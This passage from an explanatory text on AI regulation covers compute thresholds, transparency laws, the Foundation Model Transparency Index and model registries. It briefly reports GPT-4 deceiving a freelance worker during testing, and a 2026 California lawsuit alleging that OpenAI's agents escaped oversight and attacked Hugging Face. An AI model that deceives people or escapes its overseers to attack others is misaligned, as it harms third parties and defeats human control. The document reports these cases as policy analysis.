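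A threshold based on a company's revenue or spending is easy to check against its accounts and, if set high, exempts small firms. But revenue and spending are only loosely related to danger, since a rich company may build harmless models. Rules based on the area of use, which IBM's Christina Montgomery favoured, suit hiring software or medical devices, but Senator Hirono's objection about general-purpose tools still applies.

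### Calculating training compute

Training compute became the most common criterion. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter on each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. The formula applies when every parameter is used for every token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those N includes only that fraction.

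The Commission also accepts an estimate of training compute based on hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example from its guidelines, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips that could perform 300 trillion operations a second. At 50% of top speed, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

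Under the guidelines, developers count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training text, even text they later discard. They leave out safety tests and failed experiments that did not feed into the model, even if the staff learned from them. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

### A model between two lines

Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters and trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

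C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", its strictest category, but 10% below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports. If the same model had been trained on 34 trillion tokens, it would have crossed both thresholds.

In Europe, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the computing threshold, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins, and officials may therefore hear of a model before it has been trained. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue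 while officials decide. Promising good safeguards does not exempt it. Under the American order, this training run would not have required the developer to file a report.

Measurement errors this close to a threshold can change whether the rules cover a system. A 30% error in the developer's estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ could put the true figure as high as 11.7 × 10²⁵, above the American threshold.

### The lines actually drawn

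Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the table uses as a rough equivalent of the pause letter's threshold. The counts come from Epoch's list of large models, which stops around mid-2025, and from its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Rule | Line | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "More powerful than GPT-4", roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 14 by mid-2025 |
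| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | At least 2 above 10²⁶ by mid-2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | At least 324 by May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, from 12 developers, plus 22 uncertain cases |
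| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | At least 2 by mid-2025, from xAI and Anthropic; about 30 projected by the start of 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The same two lines as California | The same |

The first known model above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. As far as outsiders can tell, no developer released a model above the order's main threshold while the order was in force. The order's drafters may have partly intended this. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommended a threshold above the current generation of models but low enough to cover the next one.

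These counts are uncertain. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 estimates above 10²⁵ as high-precision, and none of the nine was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the second model above 10²⁶, was labelled speculative. Without figures from the developers, outsiders cannot reliably tell which models the rules cover.

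The number of models above fixed compute thresholds will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch's central projection was that more than 200 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. Regulators will need to handle many more models or keep raising the threshold.

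Researchers drafting international treaties disagree even more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which gave thresholds. The lowest outright ban began at 10²⁴ FLOP and the highest at 10²⁷, a thousand times more. Some proposals also limited the speed of computing clusters, and two would regulate clusters starting at 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations a second. A cluster running at 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

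### How a compute line fails

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024, cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. If that rate continued, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ about 27 months later.

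Individual models can perform better than their training compute would suggest. When Epoch AI checked its estimates against known figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. The start-up Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, although the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch suspected that the true figure was higher and kept the model on its list.

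*Distillation*, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap because the Commission's guidelines do not require the student's developer to count the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose a second company trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model from the earlier example wrote one trillion of those tokens, and the text stays private, the company must add about 10²⁴ FLOP for generating them. The total is still below the 10²⁵ threshold, although the student learned from a model trained with nine times the threshold compute. The guidelines would cover a student trained entirely on such text, because generating all 15 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

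A model can also improve its answers by computing for longer when someone uses it. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and select the best attempt. This computation is not part of training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the thresholds it compared took it into account. It costs money on every use, so fewer people can afford it, but a well-funded attacker may need only a few good answers.

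Fine-tuning lets a company build on a model that another company paid to train. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For this model, that limit would be nine times lower. A company can therefore use more compute to modify a model, without taking on a developer's duties, if the original developer has disclosed its training compute.

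Developers can also split work across models. Five specialist models of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would take four times the EU's limit in total, but none would cross it alone. The guidelines add the figures together if the developer merges the models' weights, but not merely because separate models pass tasks to one another.

Splitting a training run across several data centres does not reduce the total compute it uses, so the law still applies, but the run becomes harder to detect. *The Closing Window* argued that a compute threshold works only if advanced training needs large clusters that officials can monitor and models below the threshold are not dangerous. It considered limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Competent adversaries might disguise those transfers, and lower limits on cluster size would mean more intrusive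 monitoring.

Some small models may be dangerous without any of these techniques. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) cited a drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in less than six hours. They concluded that the criteria for registration might not track risk. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models would not have been designed to cover a chemistry model like this one.

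Larger models are also not always much more capable. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as training budgets rise. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. The same threshold can therefore miss capable models from the most efficient developers while covering ordinary models from everyone else.

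### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults. They see the threshold as a simple way to decide which models deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, noted that developers have established ways to measure compute and can estimate it before they build a model. Companies that run data centres may also be able to check the figure. The group concluded that if lawmakers used compute at all, it might work best as an initial filter and should not be the only test.

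A high threshold also limits the regulatory burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This is a good argument for a threshold near the frontier, but a weaker one for the EU's threshold, which 12 developers had crossed by mid-2025.

An outsider could in principle detect a large training run, because it occupies thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators in the three jurisdictions it examined relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. At present, the compute filter therefore works much less well when a company does not report honestly.

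Some failures of a training-compute threshold are easier to fix than others. Regulators can move the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and could use test results to decide where to set it, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggested. Moving it does little about distillation or extra computation at the time of use, which can make two models with the same training compute differ greatly in what they can do. Officials need another criterion for those cases.

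### Proposals to replace or supplement compute

The AI Act already lets the Commission place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the strictest category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In principle, this covers efficient or distilled models that fall below the threshold. However, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (February 2026) that the Commission had made detailed criteria for these decisions a lower priority.

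The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology requires it, according to its *General FAQ*. In November 2025, the technology industry group CCIA complained that the Commission's package of amendments had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). By February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. In October 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²⁵. It proposed using existing compute thresholds and capability tests to sort models into tiers that determine who may have access to them.

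American states based coverage on the company as well as the model. California's law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies, have the most extensive duties. Those that meet only the compute threshold have lighter publication duties. According to the National Law Review, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes.

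New York's original RAISE Act included a spending test. It covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that had cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered distilled models that had cost more than $5 million, which closed one of the gaps in the EU's count. According to JD Supra, a company became a "large developer" once it had trained at least one covered model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A March 2026 amendment replaced these tests with California's, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 without separate coverage for distilled models.

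Spending has some advantages over revenue as a test. A new company with billions from investors may have few customers, so a revenue test would give it lighter duties than an established rival training a similar model. Counting total spending across all training runs would also give companies less reason to divide the work among several models. But revenue appears in ordinary accounts, while a company has some freedom to decide which computing costs belong to which model.

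Lawmakers could go further and cover a company's whole AI operation, whatever the size of any one model. Such a rule could reach distilled models, combinations of smaller models and systems that the company never releases. It would still miss a small firm with an unusually efficient method, and a test based only on company size would cover large companies that pose little danger. The California report called general thresholds for developers "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The California and New York laws do not cover a company, whatever its revenue, until it begins training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

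## Publishing information about AI models

The mildest duty lawmakers can impose on the developers a rule covers is a *transparency obligation*, a legal requirement to publish specified information about a model or its developer. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval and can release the model on the planned date. The public benefit depends on what the developer must publish, in how much detail, and whether anyone can act on it.

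### What developers might have to publish

The 2023 proposals and the laws that followed drew on six main kinds of information.

| Information | Who could use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: sources, size, languages, methods of collection | Copyright owners, researchers | Finding out whose work the developer used; looking for gaps and biases |
| Training compute | Regulators, forecasters | Checking whether a legal threshold applies; tracking the pace of development |
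| Known capabilities and limits | Firms building products, ordinary users | Choosing a model; avoiding tasks it does badly |
| Evaluation results | Independent researchers, regulators | Repeating the tests; comparing models |
| Safety policies | Employees, investors, courts | Holding the developer to its promises |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Business customers, people harmed by a product | Judging whether someone used the model as its developer intended |

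Developers can satisfy most of these headings with vague answers. A developer can truthfully state that it trained a model on "publicly available data from the internet" without revealing whether it used a particular novelist's books. A test score means little without the questions, the wording of the prompts and the number of attempts the developer allowed. Even with those details, the model may have seen the answers in training, which is why Gary Marcus pressed the Senate on training data.

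### Model cards and system cards

Developers were publishing some information about their models voluntarily before anyone proposed requiring it. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed *model cards*, short documents to accompany trained models. A card would describe what a model was for, what it was not for and how well it worked, with separate results for different groups of people. One of their examples was a model that detected smiles in photographs. Its developers could report its errors separately for men and women, or for younger and older people.

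A general-purpose model has no single task, so whoever writes its model card has to choose which results to include. The public also uses the model through a product, whose filters and instructions change how it behaves. A *system card* therefore describes the model together with the safeguards around it. GPT-4's safety document, which described the model deceiving a freelance worker, was a system card.

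The developer chooses the headings of a voluntary card and can change them from one model to the next. It can also publish the card late or not at all.

### Nutrition labels and the 2023 bill

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should give AI models scorecards or "nutrition labels" showing what had gone into the models. Sam Altman called it a great idea and said companies should also publish their own test results. Gary Marcus supported labelling too.

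AI models are harder to label than food. A laboratory can measure the grams of sugar in any biscuit, but researchers have no equally settled unit for a model's honesty or its usefulness to a hacker. Unless someone writes measurement standards first, two developers could fill in the same label using different methods and produce figures that are not comparable.

On 22 December 2023, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). The bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, nine months to write standards, after consulting technical agencies, companies, academics and civil rights advocates. The standards would have specified what developers had to send to the FTC and what they had to publish, both on their own websites and on a central one.

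The bill did not itself fix the contents. It listed information that the FTC had to *consider* requiring:

- the sources, size and composition of the training data, and how the developer had filtered and labelled it
- the model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations, version and release date
- the developer's efforts to follow the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk
- results on standard tests, including how the model handled risky questions about subjects such as medicine, chemical synthesis, elections, policing and hiring
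- the computing power used to train and run the model

The FTC could have left out any of these or added others, and it would have treated a breach as an unfair or deceptive business practice. The bill's findings opened with three copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and its stated aims were to help copyright owners enforce their rights and to help consumers make informed choices. Catastrophic risk, which dominated much of the debate that year, appeared mainly in the bill's definition of a foundation model, which covered only models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health.

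The House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce the day Beyer introduced it, and LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* records no further action before that Congress ended.

Beyer introduced a new version of his bill on 26 March 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would make most of the old list compulsory and require developers to describe how they monitor and respond to incidents. It dropped the wording about helping copyright owners and would exempt fully open-source models. Developers could black out information to protect security or public safety, but trade secrets were not a permitted reason. Congress.wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* listed no progress since the bill's introduction.

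### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two months before the first bill, researchers had begun to measure how much companies published voluntarily. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford University brought together a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team wrote 100 specific yes-or-no questions, called indicators. One example in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is whether the developer discloses the size of its model. Each company is scored on its flagship model and earns one point for each indicator it satisfies.

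Of the original indicators, 32 covered the resources used to build the model, such as data, human labour and compute; 33 covered the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 35 covered its distribution and use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, revised the list and changed the split to 34, 30 and 36. For example, they now ask a developer to name the five largest sources of each type of training data and to say whether it has measured how far its training data overlaps with its tests.

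For the first edition, the researchers gathered public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies dispute the results. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. In 2025 seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, and the researchers collected the information on the other six. They used AI agents to help search and checked everything the agents found by hand.

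| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in the latest of these editions, the highest score any company had achieved. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta had fallen from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Meta and OpenAI had led the six companies that appeared in all three editions, but by 2025 they were at the bottom of that group.

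The fall in the mean exaggerates how much companies retreated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team made the criteria for several indicators stricter, so a company that published the same information as before could lose points. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index and mostly scored low. Without them, the mean would be about 49 based on Wan and colleagues' figures, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop. However, some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

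Companies remain most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Training data, compute costs and effects on society were already among the subjects they disclosed least about in 2023. Developers now publish many test results, but often don't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions, which makes published capability scores, probably the most widely quoted numbers in the industry, harder to trust.

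Companies that published their models' weights did not reliably disclose other information. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish weights, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. A model's weights do not reveal where the training data came from or who labelled it.

A high score does not mean that a model is safe. A company can earn a point by disclosing a practice that most people would dislike. The index also weights all indicators equally, so reporting water consumption counts as much as reporting the results of risk tests. The researchers do not check inside the company whether its statements are true. They found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how willing a company is to do this work.

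### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some voluntary disclosures mandatory and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds.

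Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists what it must cover. The developer has to explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. The required subjects also include how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

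A large developer must also follow its own framework. This is the strongest part of the law, because it lets the state enforce a promise that the company could once have quietly dropped. However, the company writes the framework, so it can promise little, or weaken an ambitious promise later and publish a justification.

All covered developers must publish a *transparency report* before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only include a release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

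SB 53 does not require developers to publish information about their training data or compute, two of the subjects on which companies were most secretive, according to the index. A separate California law, AB 2013, does require developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

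Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which applies only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. According to the California Assembly, legislators also removed a duty to publish risk assessments of internal models. The law requires developers to send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence. It also protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports.

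### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but her memorandum objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments the following March.

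The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's wording, including the transparency report and the permitted redactions. But it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. This gives New York a somewhat better argument against a vague document. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers can be liable for the penalty.

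New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, with power to write further rules. Large developers will pay its costs and must file a statement with it naming their main owners. An office with its own staff and budget has a better chance of noticing when a company has published nothing useful, though it will have no track record until the act takes effect in January 2027.

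### Enforcement so far

After 11 months of SB 53, outsiders had little official information on how well companies were complying. The state's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 2027, and they will be anonymous and aggregated. The law requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their documents but does not provide for routine inspection.

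In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) described part of the case as an accusation of deceptive safety claims.

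No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true. But the suit shows how a company's public assurances can be used against it, even without a law written for AI. It also shows a weakness of such assurances, since people who read OpenAI's in June 2026 could not test them, and OpenAI's account came into question only after its agents had attacked another company.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

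The federal government can *pre-empt* state laws, or override them with a federal law. Technology companies have long complained about having to follow different rules in every state. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override such laws, as Cooley noted.

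In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years. The suspension would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", and large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies.

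Both drafts proposed replacing the state duties with federal ones, whereas the 2025 ban offered no federal duties. The public could learn more or less as a result, depending on the federal text. A national duty to publish test methods and training data would go further than SB 53, but the public would learn less if the law required only a short statement about risk and barred states from asking for more.

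Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. Democrats had just won control of both chambers, starting in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected that the result would not end the patchwork of state rules but might lead to a federal standard. SB 53 already has a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

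### Whether publication changes anything

Besides the problem of unverified claims, critics of transparency rules can point out that companies choose what to emphasise. SB 53 requires summaries from large developers, and a summary can describe ten reassuring tests at length and a worrying one in a sentence. Rules that specify the tests would help, but only where researchers agree on which tests are good.

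Companies can cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold the rest. The reason is often genuine, since details of training data and methods help competitors, but an outsider cannot tell from a redacted page whether it is. IBM's score weakens the argument that a company cannot disclose much and stay in business. Still, IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not compete to have the most capable model, so its secrets may be less valuable than those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

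Publishing a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous, because others could follow it. Publishing test questions creates a more ordinary problem, since they may end up in the training data of later models and make the test unreliable. These are good reasons to redact the details of particular tests and send them to a regulator in confidence, but much weaker reasons to withhold a safety policy or how much compute was used in training.

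Few members of the public will read a long system card, and fewer could judge it. Publication works mainly through people who read such documents for work, such as journalists, researchers, lawyers and corporate buyers. The index offers some indirect support for this. Its three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell chiefly to businesses. Businesses can question a developer before signing a contract, which gives them leverage that users of a free chatbot lack.

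The best evidence that outside pressure makes companies disclose more comes from 2024. Every company in both of the first two editions published something new for the second, and companies in that edition released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Several revealed their training compute for the first time. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. The researchers' request for reports seems the most likely cause, since the new information appeared in those reports. The losses in 2025 suggest that the effect fades when companies aren't required to keep disclosing.

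Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspected that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, a legal minimum would do more good than another ranking, because it would raise the lowest level of disclosure a company can get away with.

All of this concerns what companies disclose, which is easier to measure than whether they act more safely. A developer could publish its compute, its data sources and every test result without changing how it builds or releases a model. SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks addresses conduct more directly, but officials can't enforce that requirement until they find out what happens inside a company.

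## Registering models and reporting to governments

Officials can learn more about what happens inside a company by requiring it to report to them in confidence. The company can give an agency details it would never publish, such as the design of a model still in training or the exact prompts that drew out dangerous knowledge about pathogens. Neither competitors nor the public see the report, so the public has to trust the agency to read it.

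A reporting duty also differs from a licence because the company doesn't have to wait for an official to approve its plans. It sends the information by the deadline and can carry on, even if the official who reads it is alarmed. To stop the company, the agency would need some other legal power. A *registry* is a lasting form of this duty, in which the government keeps an entry for each model and the developer keeps the entry up to date.

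### The registry proposed in July 2023

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, set out the best-known plan for registering AI models. Gillian Hadfield was a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They were concerned that governments knew too little about AI models, and pointed out that even AI companies could only guess what their competitors had built.

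Under their plan, developers would have to register any model above a threshold based on size and capabilities, set slightly above GPT-4. Businesses that only used such models would not have to register. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. The three thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the government start without a new act of Congress.

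The developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry in confidence. The developer would keep the model itself and the training data files, so the registry would have no copy of the model to test.

The plan would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. A hospital buying access to GPT-4's successor, for example, would ask OpenAI for evidence of registration, because the hospital itself would break the law by using an unregistered model. This would give a government some leverage over foreign developers. It may be unable to fine them, but it could still punish their customers at home. The ban would do much less about open-weight models run on private computers, because there would be no supplier or sale to check.

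A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the registry. Nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model, so removal would take the product off the market. This makes the registry look more like a licensing scheme. An official with wide discretion to call a disclosure "inadequate" could block a model for other reasons. A law could reduce this risk by listing exactly what an entry must contain and giving developers time to correct mistakes.

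Hadfield and colleagues wanted the registry to help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and bans on biological weapons. They expected most companies that registered to be harmless, so the registry would help the police mainly by revealing who had tried to avoid it. They also thought that running it would teach civil servants about AI, and that it could later support licences for particular uses, such as managing a power grid.

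They contrasted their plan with the EU's draft AI Act, which would have put details of foundation models in a public database and imposed other duties. A confidential registry would protect trade secrets, but outsiders could not check whether the office was doing its job.

### The fuller design of 2024

The following year, Hadfield, McKernon and colleagues proposed what a registry entry should contain. Besides the items on the 2023 list, developers would report the computing power and hardware used, a broad description of the model's architecture, the security protecting it, the results of any tests, and how they monitored the model after release. They would register each model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. To save work, a developer could group similar models into a family and keep full details only for the most capable ones.

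Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so a developer that stayed off the registry would lose sales even if no official noticed. The government would also fine companies a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply. McKernon and colleagues regarded the customers' duty as the main means of enforcement and the fines as secondary.

They rejected compulsory safety standards and licences for the time being. In their view, licensing suits mature industries with well-understood risks, while methods for testing AI and securing laboratories were still developing. Governments could use a registry to ask companies what tests they had done, without requiring any. This would keep the burden low, but companies that had done few tests would have little to report.

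McKernon and colleagues denied that the registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they listed future measures it could support, including licences, compulsory audits and mandatory off switches for very capable models. Someone who opposes those measures has a reason to oppose the registry too, even if the registration form is short.

McKernon and colleagues also pointed out that registries are common in other industries. Companies must register any chemical they make in or import into the EU in quantities above one tonne a year, and American laboratories must register if they handle certain dangerous pathogens. These examples show that registration is workable. But the pathogen programme also inspects laboratories and checks the backgrounds of key staff, and European officials evaluate the chemical companies' safety data. The proposed AI registry would not have required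 inspections or safety data, so it would have been weaker than the schemes it was modelled on.

### Sharing different information with different people

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share some safety information with other developers and independent experts, as well as government. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind and several people who had also co-written "Frontier AI Regulation".

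Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company developed and used its models, including current and planned training runs. Companies would share information about dangers, incidents and safeguards more widely. For example, a developer would tell only the government which data centres it had used for training. If it found that the model could discover unknown software flaws, it would also tell the other participants, so that they could check their own models for the same ability.

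Developers would receive this shared information only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join a voluntary scheme and stop competitors from benefiting without contributing. Kolt and colleagues also suggested that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith.

The two kinds of information are not always easy to separate. A new method for making a model follow instructions may improve safety but also make the product more valuable, so a company would want to keep it from competitors. Kolt and colleagues did not specify exactly where to draw the line. They also left open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reached a certain capability level.

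### China: filing before public release

China has required companies to file details of certain algorithms since 2022. Its original registry covered systems that recommend or generate content and could influence public opinion. According to McKernon and colleagues, a company had ten days after launch to submit basic details and an assessment of its own system.

China's stricter rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice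 this covers public chatbots, and companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August.

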